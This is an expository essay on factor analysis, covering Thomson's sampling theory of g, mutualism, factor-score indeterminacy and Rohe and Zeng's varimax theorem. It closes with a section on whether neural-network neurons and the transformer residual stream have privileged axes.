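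If two tests use shares p₁ and p₂, they draw on p₁N and p₂N bonds. The second draw takes no account of the first, so on average it picks up a share p₂ of the first test's bonds, and the tests have p₁p₂N bonds in common. Putting these numbers into the dice formula gives

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

Suppose three tests use 64%, 49% and 36% of the bonds. Their correlations are the same as those a single factor would produce with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

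| Tests | Random shares of many bonds | One factor |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| First and third | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Second and third | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

One factor can fit almost any three positive correlations, so the agreement is more informative with a fourth test. If that test uses a quarter of the bonds, it correlates with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 all equal 0.168, so every tetrad difference is zero, as Spearman's check requires.

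The formula gives an average over many random draws, so any single draw will differ from it slightly. With 100 bonds, the correlation between the first two tests would typically differ from the formula by about 0.04, and with 10,000 bonds by about 0.004. The more causes there are, the more closely the table resembles one produced by a single cause. According to *A gaggle of g's*, Raymond Cattell, a former pupil of Spearman's, remembered feeling "something near panic" when he first met Thomson's argument, and said that his later work on plasmodes had helped to reassure him.

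### Whether the bonds add up to g

A follower of Spearman can answer that g still exists, as the total of all a person's bonds. A test with share p correlates with that total at pN / √(pN × N) = √p, which gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the three tests. Among people with the same total, the tests on average do not correlate. The total therefore has every property the factor model requires of g. *A gaggle of g's* similarly objects that a bond which can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, and that Thomson's shares are g loadings under another name.

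Thomson thought this missed his point. He complained in 1949 that people took him to mean only that g was composite, when he meant that the causes behind it were "an inextricable tangle". Two people with the same g have the same amount of one thing in Spearman's theory, but in Thomson's they have the same total, which may come from quite different bonds, and strengthening one bond would hardly change it. This difference matters to anyone who looks for g in the brain or the genes, though a school that only wants to predict a student's next test score could use either theory.

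Some evidence does count against the sampling theory. In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, listed three problems that Eysenck and another psychologist, Arthur Jensen, had identified:

- Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they should draw on few bonds.
- Some tests that seem unrelated, such as scanning a picture and scanning one's memory, correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
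- Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, when the loss of shared bonds should impair many.

These objections are strongest if a bond is something definite, such as a small piece of brain tissue. Thomson never committed himself to that, which protects his theory from them but also leaves it with few predictions of its own.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another mechanism, mutualism, and compared the mind to a lake. Suppose lakes with better water also have more plants and more kinds of animals. A factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality, but an ecologist would probably explain the correlations by how the parts of a lake affect one another. Mental abilities may also affect one another as a child develops. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which make memory more efficient.

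For each ability i, the model is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. Here xᵢ is the present level of the ability, aᵢ its speed of growth, and Kᵢ the level it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ measures how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

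Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every person's limits independently, so that a high limit for one ability said nothing about the others, and set every M to 0.05. With these numbers, the last equation works out to

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

The sum contributes to every ability, so any two of them correlate at 0.51. The simulated correlations were close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. The researchers got nearly the same table when they removed the mutual help and made the limits themselves correlate at 0.5, a setup closer to Spearman's theory. The correlations disappeared when the simulation had neither mutual help nor correlated limits.

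The model can also produce second-order factors like those Thurstone found. When abilities strengthened one another strongly within each of four groups (0.08) and weakly between groups (0.02), the analysis gave four correlated factors with a general factor above them. But some versions of mutualism have no equivalent factor model, such as one in which the abilities form a circle and each strengthens the next.

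The three theories can produce the same correlations, but they differ in what happens when an ability is changed. In the simulated population, raising one person's limit for one ability by one point raises that ability by 1.14 points and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. In Spearman's theory, improving the part of a score that is specific to one test does not affect the other tests. In Thomson's, strengthening a bond improves scores only on the tests that use it. A training experiment could in principle distinguish the theories, which is not possible with a table of scores from one occasion.

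In 1949, Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's test performance in their first three years and their performance at 18. Mutualism predicts something like this, because final levels of ability in the model depend on neither the starting levels nor the speeds of growth. But the finding is only modest support for mutualism, since infant tests may measure different things from adult tests.

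### Causes, summaries and candidates

Psychologists have held different views of what a factor is. Spearman took g to be a cause, perhaps a kind of mental energy. Others used factors as summaries of scores. *A gaggle of g's* cites the British psychologist Cyril Burt as an example. Thomson leaned towards this view too. He wrote in 1950 that his objections would vanish if factors were only statistical coefficients, perhaps no more real than an average or an index of the cost of living. He allowed that g might still become real in the sense of being "useful and influential in the lives of men", but dropped this passage from the next edition of his book a year later.

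Thurstone's advice to check interpretations on new tests and new groups fits a third view, in which a factor is a possible cause that needs outside evidence. The statistician David Bartholomew took a similar position on g, in a passage that van der Maas and colleagues quote. He argued that factor analysis shows the scores are what we would expect if g existed, but "some other mechanism could have produced the correlation".

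The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on factors as causes. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), he accused Spearman and Burt of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. He argued, in part, that if Thurstone could make g disappear by rotating the axes, g could hardly be an object in the head.

The charge is fair against anyone who treats a principal component as a cause. Borsboom (2006), a Dutch psychologist who studies measurement, makes this point about personality traits. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, so it cannot cause them. A common factor is different because the model does not treat it as a sum of the scores. Rotation is also weaker evidence against g than Gould supposed, since a general factor can reappear at the second level, as it did for Thurstone.

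John B. Carroll, who had devised the first workable rotation criterion, replied to Gould in *Reflections on Stephen Jay Gould's The mismeasure of man (1981)* (1995). Quillette's *The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould* (2019), an article hostile to Gould, counts Carroll among the critics who exposed gaps in Gould's understanding. Van der Maas and colleagues, who reject a causal g, list Carroll among the psychologists who accept a general factor "at least as a working hypothesis". Someone who holds g as a hypothesis, and would give it up if the evidence went against it, has not reified it in the way Gould described. *A gaggle of g's*, citing an earlier book by Carroll, doubts that reification is a mistake at all, and adds that a theorist who replaces one g with a great many bonds is reifying too. This is a good reply to followers of Thomson who believe the bonds exist, but not to Thomson's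 original argument, which needed the dice only as a counterexample.

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that psychologists' factor models are hard to justify unless latent variables, their general term for hidden variables such as factors, are real entities. The alternatives are that a latent variable is a useful fiction or only a calculation from the scores. But in the equations, the scores depend on the factor. Researchers also call a weighted sum of the scores an estimate of the factor, and there would be nothing to estimate if the factor were only that sum.

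This argument is about what users of the model ought to believe, and doesn't show that any particular factor exists. Borsboom and colleagues accept that a good fit doesn't prove that one exists, but think it can be evidence. The fit of a one-factor model supports g over a theory of unrelated abilities, but not over random bonds or mutualism when those theories predict the same correlations.

A factor's causal role may also be limited to differences between people. Suppose that 70% of people with John's level of intelligence answer a certain question correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them might always get it right and the rest never. The usual model, fitted to one test session, cannot distinguish these cases. Intelligence might therefore explain why John scores lower than his sister without describing any process in John's head. The philosopher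 Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?*, crediting the objection with bringing out the strong assumptions behind such models.

### A second indeterminacy

Suppose that Spearman was right, and that one factor lies behind the three tests with loadings of exactly 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Even a psychologist who knew this couldn't work out how much of the factor each student has. The model explains a student's three scores by four hidden numbers, one for the factor and one for the remainder of each test, and three scores aren't enough to determine all four.

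Johnson's *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (2014) explains how to construct rival sets of factor scores. The construction starts with the best prediction of the factor from the tests, a weighted sum written f̂. Its correlation with the factor is the multiple correlation R, and its variance is R². For a single factor, R² = S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over the tests and λ is each test's loading. Here S = 3.30, so R² = 3.30/4.30 = 0.77.

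The factor must have variance one, so f̂ is not enough. Every possible set of factor scores has the form

f = f̂ + u

where u has the missing variance, 1 − R² = 0.23, and does not correlate with any of the tests. Nothing else about u matters. We could toss a coin for each student and set u to 0.48 for heads and −0.48 for tails. The resulting scores correlate with the tests at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and they leave uncorrelated remainders, so they satisfy the model perfectly.

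Now exchange heads and tails, which gives f* = f̂ − u. These scores satisfy the model equally well. If a student's test results predict an average amount of the factor, and her coin came up heads, she is 0.48 standard deviations above average on the first set of scores and 0.48 below on the second. Both sets have variance one, so their correlation is

R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1

which is 0.53 for these tests. Louis Guttman showed in 1955 that no two valid sets can correlate less than this. If R² is 0.5, the minimum is zero, and two psychologists could rank the same students in completely unrelated ways without contradicting the model or the data. If R² is lower still, the two rankings could run in opposite directions.

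Unlike rotation, this indeterminacy leaves the loadings unchanged. All the correlations between the tests, the factor and the remainders also stay the same. Johnson notes that testing more students would not help here either.

The estimate f̂ is a weighted sum of the tests, and Johnson proves that no such sum can satisfy the model, because the remainders would no longer be uncorrelated with one another and with the factor. We therefore cannot drop u and call f̂ the factor. Users of linear models have to choose between principal components, which have exact scores but cannot be the common cause of the tests because they are sums of them, and common factors, which could be a cause but have no exact scores. Gould called factor analysis a "brutally empirical" technique, but Johnson thinks the opposite is true. The factor model adds an unknown part for the sake of an explanation, whereas a researcher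 who cared only about prediction would stop at f̂.

### The dispute over factor scores

The American mathematician Edwin B. Wilson discovered the problem in the 1920s. He tried to explain it to Spearman at a dinner at Harvard, where nobody could follow him, and then published it in 1928. Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's*, recounts how statisticians and psychologists discussed it widely for several years, then lost sight of it as Thurstone's multiple-factor methods became popular. A new generation had much the same argument in the 1970s. Steiger took a side in it, so his history isn't neutral.

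One proposed solution to Wilson's problem is to add more tests. Twenty tests that each load 0.7 on the factor would raise the minimum correlation between rival scores to 0.90, and the minimum would approach one as more such tests were added. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* (1994), calls this circular, because it assumes that tests nobody has written yet will depend on the same factor. He thinks new tests would almost certainly bring in other factors and change the old one. Stanley Mulaik, a psychologist who wrote a leading textbook on factor analysis, proposed adding tests over a series of studies and checking each time whether the factor held up. Steiger answers that even if it does, the scores are only as definite as the latest set of tests makes them, and if it doesn't, the researcher can always say that the new tests came from the wrong domain.

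Steiger is right that an infinite set of tests doesn't help a researcher who has only twelve. But he seems too hard on Mulaik. Mulaik's studies could at least produce evidence against a factor, and a factor that held up in several of them would have stronger support and a narrower range of possible scores.

Roderick McDonald, another psychometrician, answered instead that the factor is one definite variable whose values we don't know, so the rival scores are competing guesses and most of them are wrong. This view makes sense for Thurstone's boxes. If someone lost the record of their heights, many sets of numbers might fit the remaining measures, but each box would still have only one height. To apply the view to g, a psychologist has to assume that g exists apart from the tests, and would need some other way to measure it to find out which scores are right.

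## Rohe and Zeng's theorem: when the data do fix the axes

As the two hypothetical schools showed, individual scores can contain patterns that a table of correlations leaves out. Rohe and Zeng proved that varimax can use such patterns to find the true axes if the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution. Data can therefore favour one set of axes for many non-Gaussian factors, though not for Gaussian ones. Many readers had concluded that data could never do so, because textbooks had taught for decades that rotation makes no difference to the fit.

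### Round clouds and Maxwell's theorem

Suppose two abilities are independent and Gaussian, each with mean zero and variance one. The density of students at the point (f₁, f₂) is then proportional to

exp(−f₁²/2) × exp(−f₂²/2) = exp(−(f₁² + f₂²)/2)

The standard Gaussian density depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of students is round and looks the same after any rotation. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that all rotations therefore fit equally well under the Gaussian model, so even a complete record of every student's scores would not determine the axes.

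The physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed in an 1860 paper on gases that independent variables form a round cloud only if they are Gaussian. The density of two independent variables is a product, p(f₁)p(f₂), so its logarithm is a sum, log p(f₁) + log p(f₂). If the cloud is round, this sum can depend only on f₁² + f₂². That requires log p(f) to be a constant plus a multiple of f², which makes p Gaussian. With any other independent factors, some directions through the cloud look different from others, and a method could in principle use the difference to find the axes.

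Independence matters as much as the shape of the distribution. Suppose two dimensions of mood are independent and Gaussian, but half the people use the rating scale more boldly, which doubles their scores on both. The scores are still uncorrelated and have heavier tails than a Gaussian, but they are no longer independent, because someone with an extreme score on one is more likely to have an extreme score on the other. The cloud of points is still round, so nobody could find axes in it.

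### What varimax does to the scores

Kurtosis measures how heavy a variable's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Every Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3. Variables that are usually near their mean but occasionally far from it have a higher kurtosis, and statisticians call them leptokurtic.

Kaiser applied varimax to loadings. Rohe and Zeng also apply it to scores, after transforming them to have mean zero, variance one and no correlation. Rotation preserves these properties, so the average squared score in each column is always 1. Varimax adds up the variance of the squared scores in each column. For these scores, that variance is the column's kurtosis minus 1, so maximising varimax is the same as maximising the total kurtosis.

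The penalty that distinguishes varimax from quartimax is constant here, so the two criteria choose the same axes, although they gave opposite results for the loadings of the six tests. In the published discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper, Siroki and Strimmer asked whether the other orthomax criteria would work as well as varimax. For scores scaled this way they would, because all the orthomax criteria then differ only by a constant.

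Take two independent factors with variance one and the same kurtosis κ, and turn the axes through an angle θ. Each new factor is a mixture of the old ones, and its kurtosis is

3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The last bracket equals 1 at the true axes and falls to 1/2 at 45 degrees, so mixing the factors moves the kurtosis towards 3, whether it starts above or below 3.

Suppose each factor is zero 90% of the time and otherwise plus or minus one. Its variance is 0.1 and its average fourth power is also 0.1, so its kurtosis is 0.1/0.1² = 10. Turning the axes by 45 degrees lowers the kurtosis to 3 + 7/2 = 6.5. Varimax picks the axes with the higher total, which are the true ones. If the factors are uniform, with every value between two limits equally likely, the same turn raises the kurtosis from 1.8 to 2.4. Varimax then picks axes 45 degrees from the true ones, which is the largest possible error.

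| Two independent factors | Kurtosis on the true axes | Kurtosis after 45 degrees | Varimax chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero 90% of the time, otherwise ±1 | 10 and 10 | 6.5 and 6.5 | The true axes |
| Gaussian | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | No particular axes |
| Uniform | 1.8 and 1.8 | 2.4 and 2.4 | Axes 45 degrees off |
| One always ±1, the other Gaussian | 1 and 3 | 2.5 and 2.5 | Axes 45 degrees off |

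The last row is an example from the discussant Kaizheng Wang. The points lie on two parallel lines. The data determine the axes, and anyone could draw them correctly from the plot, but varimax finds the wrong ones.

In the hypothetical school where every student differs from the average on both factors, if all four combinations of above and below average are equally common, the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis of 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees raises the kurtosis to 2 and makes the scores sparse. Varimax chooses these sparse axes, but the scores on them are not independent, since a student with a nonzero score on one factor always has a zero on the other. Whether to accept these axes depends on whether real factors should be independent or sparse, which no plot of the students can settle.

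### The theorem

Rohe and Zeng avoid this conflict by assuming that the factors are both independent and leptokurtic. Their population theorem, which describes what varimax would find with unlimited data, makes four assumptions:

- Each person's set of factor scores is an independent draw from the same distribution.
- A person's scores on different factors are independent of one another, though the factors may have different distributions.
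- Every factor has variance one.
- Every factor has a kurtosis above 3.

Under these assumptions, the rotations with the highest expected varimax score are exactly those that recover the true axes, up to the order and signs of the factors. With ten factors, there are 10! × 2¹⁰ (about 3.7 billion) such rotations, all describing the same ten axes. The assumption about variance does not restrict the model, because another part of the model can absorb each factor's scale.

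Bickel and colleagues asked in the discussion whether the assumption about kurtosis is necessary. For two factors it is stronger than it needs to be. If their kurtoses are κ₁ and κ₂, the total after a turn is

6 + (κ₁ + κ₂ − 6)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

Varimax therefore finds the true axes whenever the two kurtoses average more than 3, even if one of them is below 3, as with kurtoses of 10 and 1.8.

Rohe and Zeng's main theorem extends the result to noisy data, including counts and yes-or-no answers. As the numbers of people and measurements grow together, the estimated scores approach the true ones for every person. The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate scores from a battery of six tests. Rohe and Zeng extract the factors with PCA, which they acknowledge is biased because it doesn't account for unique variance.

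The theorem also doesn't cover varimax as most psychologists use it. Before rotating, common programs stretch each component according to how much variance it explains, and Kaiser's normal varimax also rescales each row. Rohe and Zeng do neither, and show that the stretching can make independent factors look correlated. Kaiser later recommended using components of equal length and leaving out the row scaling.

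### Why Thurstone's streaks are evidence

Thurstone looked for zeros and never mentioned kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng connect the two. They prove that if a variable has a finite fourth moment and is exactly zero more than 5/6 of the time, but not always, then its kurtosis is above 3.

The reason is easy to see for a variable with mean zero and variance one. If a share p of its values are nonzero, those values have an average square of 1/p. Their average fourth power is at least the square of that, 1/p². Including the zeros multiplies this average by p, so the kurtosis is at least 1/p. A factor that is nonzero a tenth of the time has a kurtosis of at least 10, and the example above has exactly 10. By this argument, being zero more than two thirds of the time would be enough for a kurtosis above 3. The stricter threshold of 5/6 also covers variables whose mean is not zero. For example, a yes-or-no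 variable has a kurtosis above 3 when the rarer answer makes up less than about 21% of the values.

The points in Thurstone's radial streaks are near zero on one axis or the other, and a Gaussian cloud has no streaks. When Thurstone distrusted plots without streaks, he was in effect checking a condition that varimax needs. He didn't think of it that way, because he never treated the numbers in his plots as random draws and so had no true axes to estimate.

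Kurtosis can be high without any zeros, and a sparse table can still fall short of the threshold. If each row has two nonzero entries, spread evenly over the columns, more than 5/6 of the entries are zero only when there are more than twelve factors. Yang Liu, another discussant, used a similar count to argue that the condition is restrictive when there are few factors. A researcher with five factors would do better to compute the kurtosis directly.

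### Finding disciplines in journal citations

The main example in the published paper uses citations between academic journals. The data table has a row and a column for each of 22,688 journals. An entry is 1 if, in a 5% sample of citations, papers in the row's journal cited the column's journal more than five times. Otherwise it is 0. Only about one entry in a thousand is 1. Rohe and Zeng scaled the table to reduce the influence of heavily cited journals such as *Nature*, and then proceeded in three steps:

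1. They subtracted the row and column averages.
2. They computed the leading principal components and scaled them to the same length.
3. They rotated the components with varimax.

If the factors are independent, the components from the second step are close to the true factors turned by an unknown rotation. Varimax, unlike PCA, can undo that rotation because it uses fourth powers. PCA uses only variances and correlations, which are the same for every rotation of the scaled components.

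With ten factors, the computation took 1.3 seconds on a laptop. The unrotated components had streaks at odd angles, and varimax lined these up with the axes. Rohe and Zeng looked for title words typical of each factor's high-scoring journals and named the factors accordingly: medicine, cell biology, psychology and neuroscience, materials and chemistry, ecology, earth science, computing, mathematics, economics and dentistry. The rotation did not use the titles, so the factors' agreement with familiar disciplines is good evidence that these axes are not arbitrary.

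The factors depend on how many the analyst asks for. With ten factors, three leading statistics journals scored highest on computing and economics, while the *Annals of Probability* scored highest on mathematics. With fifty, all four belonged to a single factor for probability and statistics, which split in two with a hundred. Rohe and Zeng think there is no single correct number of factors. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, concludes that the factors are potentially interpretable categories but not "fixed scientific realities". He adds that a reader must already know what the disciplines are to recognise them.

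High kurtosis can also come from oddities in the data. In the 2020 version of the paper, Rohe and Zeng analysed 300,000 *New York Times* articles and removed twelve of the first fifty components because each was concentrated on relatively few articles. Such a component has very high kurtosis, but it may describe only those few articles.

### Independent component analysis

Engineers arrived at much the same idea while trying to separate mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. Their method, independent component analysis (ICA), assumes that the sources are independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. The analyst first whitens the data, converting them to uncorrelated variables with variance one, and then rotates the axes until the components are as non-Gaussian as possible. Mixtures of independent variables tend to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves,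 so the least Gaussian components should be the original sources.

PCA followed by varimax is a form of ICA, though varimax is decades older. Bickel and colleagues compare this method with FastICA, one version of which maximises the sum of the squared differences between each kurtosis and 3. Squaring makes a kurtosis below 3 count as much as one equally far above it. For two uniform factors, the sum is 2 × 1.2² = 2.88 on the true axes and 0.72 after a turn of 45 degrees, so FastICA finds the true axes. Varimax picks the axes at 45 degrees, which are as far from the true ones as possible. Other versions of ICA work even when the kurtosis is exactly 3, provided the factors differ from a Gaussian in some other way.

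Varimax is therefore a reasonable choice when a researcher has reason to expect sparse factors. Otherwise, a method that also detects light tails is safer.

### Nearly Gaussian factors and small samples

Real factors are probably never exactly Gaussian, so by Maxwell's theorem, enough data might always reveal the axes, but the amount needed depends on how far the factors are from Gaussian. Marianna Pensky simulated pairs of heavy-tailed factors with no measurement noise and recorded how many standard deviations varimax's scores were from the true ones.

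| Kurtosis of the factors | Error with 100 cases | Error with 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 3.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Rotating two axes at random would give an average error of about 0.39. With a kurtosis of 3.25, varimax did only slightly better, and using five times as many cases hardly helped.

Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, worked out how many cases varimax needs. With k factors of kurtosis κ, and again no noise, it succeeds if the number of cases n is well above the larger of

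k log n / (κ − 3)² and k² (log n)² / (κ − 3)

Halving the distance between the kurtosis and 3 quadruples the first quantity and doubles the second. These amounts are enough, but Han and Zhang could not say whether all of them are necessary. They proved that varimax fails when n is below roughly k², so fifty factors would need on the order of 2,500 cases.

With too few people, the rotation can fail because an axis can point straight at one person. With k independent factors, a typical person is about √k from the centre. If an axis passes through her, her score on it is about √k, and its fourth power is about k². Pointing axes at k/2 different people adds about k³/2 to the total of the fourth powers. The true axes give a total of about κnk over all n people, where κ is the average fourth power of a score. If n is much smaller than k², the accidental axes give the larger total, so the rotation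 chooses them, and each describes one person instead of a factor.

The best criterion also depends on the kind of factor. In simulations with five factors, Yunxiao Chen and Gongjun Xu compared varimax with L1 rotation, which minimises the sum of absolute values. L1 was more accurate when half the scores were zero, and varimax when the scores had heavy tails but no zeros.

### People's scores and questionnaire items

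For mental tests, the theorem helps only if abilities are clearly non-Gaussian. Many test scores roughly follow a bell curve, and if the abilities behind them do too, plots of students cannot settle the dispute between Spearman and Thurstone.

Verbal and numerical ability are also correlated, which violates the assumption of independence. Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax works well with correlated factors in practice. They cite Kaiser, who tried a more elaborate correction in 40 or 50 studies and found that the corrected factors correlated at 0.99 with the originals on average. But this only compares two procedures, which could both be wrong in the same way.

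Pargent and colleagues, three psychologists who contributed to the discussion, looked for streaks in 687 people's answers to 300 personality items and in smartphone data from 624 people. They found streaks in the loadings but not in people's scores. When they filled in missing values and processed the data badly, streaks appeared in the scores, but on components that made no sense.

Rohe and Zeng's theorem also applies to loadings, so streaks in the loadings could identify the axes, but only if the items, rather than the people, are the random draws. Psychologists usually write items with particular traits in mind, and if they write many items for one trait and few that mix it with another, a streak will appear. Meyer and Shack's mood words had the same problem, since adding a few words would have moved the axes without any change in the people. Streaks in a questionnaire's loadings partly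 reflect how psychologists chose the items.

### A bias that testing more people cannot remove

In *Beyond Vintage Rotation*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a stricter requirement, that a rotation criterion exactly recover a fixed table of true loadings with many zeros when there is no sampling error. They found that varimax often fails to meet this requirement.

Suppose three tests load 1 on the first factor and 0 on the second, three load 0 and 1, and two mixed tests load 0.8 and 0.6. Varimax turns the axes by 2.4 degrees, and the six zeros become loadings of about 0.04 in size. Like other smooth criteria, varimax hardly penalises such small loadings, so moving the first axis slightly towards the mixed tests improves its score.

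Most classical criteria are smooth and treat positive and negative loadings alike. Cui and colleagues prove that for any such criterion, there are sparse tables it cannot recover, even as a local optimum. They also show that L1, which is not smooth at zero, is biased for some tables.

This is compatible with Rohe and Zeng's theorem, which assumes that the loadings are random draws. Over a large population of tests, the pulls in different directions cancel out, but in a particular battery they usually do not. The bias shrinks as tests are added, but Rohe and Zeng's bound on it falls only with the fourth root of the number of tests, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many tests. Testing more people does not change the bias. The analyst also cannot estimate the bias and subtract it, because it depends on the true loadings, and the true table and the rotated one fit the data equally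 well.

Cui and colleagues simulated yes-or-no answers with five factors, using between 1,000 and 3,000 people and similar numbers of questions. The varimax loadings were fairly accurate, but their 95% confidence intervals were unreliable at every sample size because the bias was about as large as the random error. The intervals contained the right values close to 95% of the time once the researchers subtracted the bias, but they had to calculate it from the true loadings, which are known only in a simulation. A loading of 0.04 in place of a zero hardly matters for naming the factors, but it matters a great deal for testing whether a question is related to a trait.

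Their replacement, Folomin (short for "folded loss minimisation"), uses a function with a sharp point at zero that levels off for large loadings, so moving a loading away from zero immediately increases the loss, but changing one from 0.80 to 0.81 does not. The procedure first finds groups of questions whose predicted answers are proportional to one another. It draws an axis through each of the largest groups and then adjusts the axes slightly. The method allows the factors to correlate. In the simulations, about 95% of its intervals contained the true loadings once there were more than 2,000 people and questions.

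Folomin can work with Gaussian factors, as it did in these simulations, where the information about the axes came entirely from the loadings. It assumes that the pure questions for each factor, which load on that factor alone, outnumber the questions pointing in any one mixed direction. Under this condition the sparse table is unique apart from the order and scale of its columns, which is one answer to Thurstone's question about when a simple structure is the only one.

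Thurstone's boxes do not meet the condition. In the idealised version of the 26 measures, only h measures height alone, while hl, 2h + 2l and √(h² + l²) all point in the same direction, a mix of height and length. A search for the largest groups would therefore start from the wrong axes.

Cui and colleagues also applied Folomin to the answers that 335 people in the UK gave to 300 questions about five personality traits. Most questions loaded mainly on the trait they were meant to measure. One exception was "Like to begin new things", a question about openness that depended strongly on conscientiousness. The finding is plausible, but the significance tests behind it deserve some caution, because even the smallest simulation had about three times as many people and questions.

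## Neurons and the residual stream: whether a network has axes of its own

Psychologists have to infer factors from test scores because they cannot see how a mind produces its answers. Researchers who study a neural network can also read its equations. If the equations create a privileged basis, features may line up with its axes. The obvious candidates for these axes are the neurons, the units whose outputs are the coordinates of an activation.

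### Neurons against random directions

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that neurons in the later layers of image networks were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues quote this finding in *Network Dissection* (2017) as "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations". If that were right, calling a neuron a lamp detector would tell us little about the network, because most mixtures of neurons could be labelled just as well.

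Bau and colleagues tested the claim on AlexNet, an early image network, in a version trained to recognise places. They used its fifth convolutional layer, conv5, which has 256 neurons. Each neuron produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position in the image. The test went as follows:

1. Take a large set of images labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, from colours to objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels.
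2. For each neuron, find the level that its response exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions, and mark those positions.
3. Compare the marked region with the region labelled for each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the area that either one covers.
4. Call the neuron a detector of its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.
5. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector.

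They then multiplied the layer's output by a random rotation and repeated the test, treating each rotated axis as if it were a neuron. The rotated axes detected 80 per cent fewer concepts. When they tried smaller rotations, the number of concepts detected fell as the rotation increased.

The rotation removes no information, since the next layer could undo it. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested whether a network could learn from the rotated version. They froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones, reaching 51.9 per cent accuracy without the rotation and 51.7 per cent with it. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of detected concepts dropped in both.

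The threshold for a "detector" is low, since two regions of equal size score 0.04 if they share only about 8 per cent of their area. The comparison between neurons and random axes is still fair, because both had to pass the same threshold. It refutes the claim that neurons are no better than random directions, but some other set of axes might do better than the neurons.

The 2013 comparison relied on the images that activated a direction most, which Zhou and colleagues found can be misleading. For one random mixture, the top images consistently showed heads, but a single neuron matched heads better over the whole dataset.

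### How an activation function singles out axes

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that in a network made only of matrix multiplications, the next layer can undo any rotation, so any neuron could represent anything.

Most layers also apply an activation function to each neuron separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the inputs become 0 and −1.41. ReLU turns both into 0, and they stay 0 when we rotate the axes back. A rotation before the activation function therefore changes what the network computes. Bau and colleagues could rotate conv5 without harm only because they rotated its output after the activation function.

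This is a possible reason for features to line up with neurons, but it doesn't prove that they will. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the connection by designing activation functions that act along other directions. Bird trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, including one with 24 neurons and an activation function with 48 preferred directions. The measurements came from a layer with no activation function immediately before it, so the function could not itself push the values into place. After training, the activations gathered around the function's preferred directions or their opposites, rather than around the neuron axes. This is good causal evidence for the connection, though only from small networks.

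Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity during training, made AlexNet slightly more accurate but left it with far fewer concept detectors. They suspect that the rescaling lets a network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

### The residual stream can turn freely

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream for each word or word piece. Each layer reads this vector through one matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another. Activation functions are applied inside the layers, never to the coordinates of the stream.

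Write x for the stream, W_in and W_out for the matrices that read and write, and g for the computation in between. The layer replaces x with x + W_out g(W_in x). Now rotate the stream to Rx, and replace W_in with W_in R′ and W_out with RW_out. The layer then produces

Rx + RW_out g(W_in R′Rx) = R(x + W_out g(W_in x))

Since R′R is the identity, g receives the same input as before, and the new stream is the old one rotated. If we make the same change in every layer, in the word embeddings at the start, and in the matrix that produces the final output, the model gives the same answers, because the rotations cancel as RR′ does in the factor model.

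Normalisation complicates this a little, because most transformers rescale the stream before a layer reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation doesn't change. Layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, ..., 1). That step singles out a direction, but it treats all the coordinates alike. Both methods usually multiply each coordinate by a learned scale as well, and those scales have to be multiplied into the matrices that read the stream before the stream is rotated.

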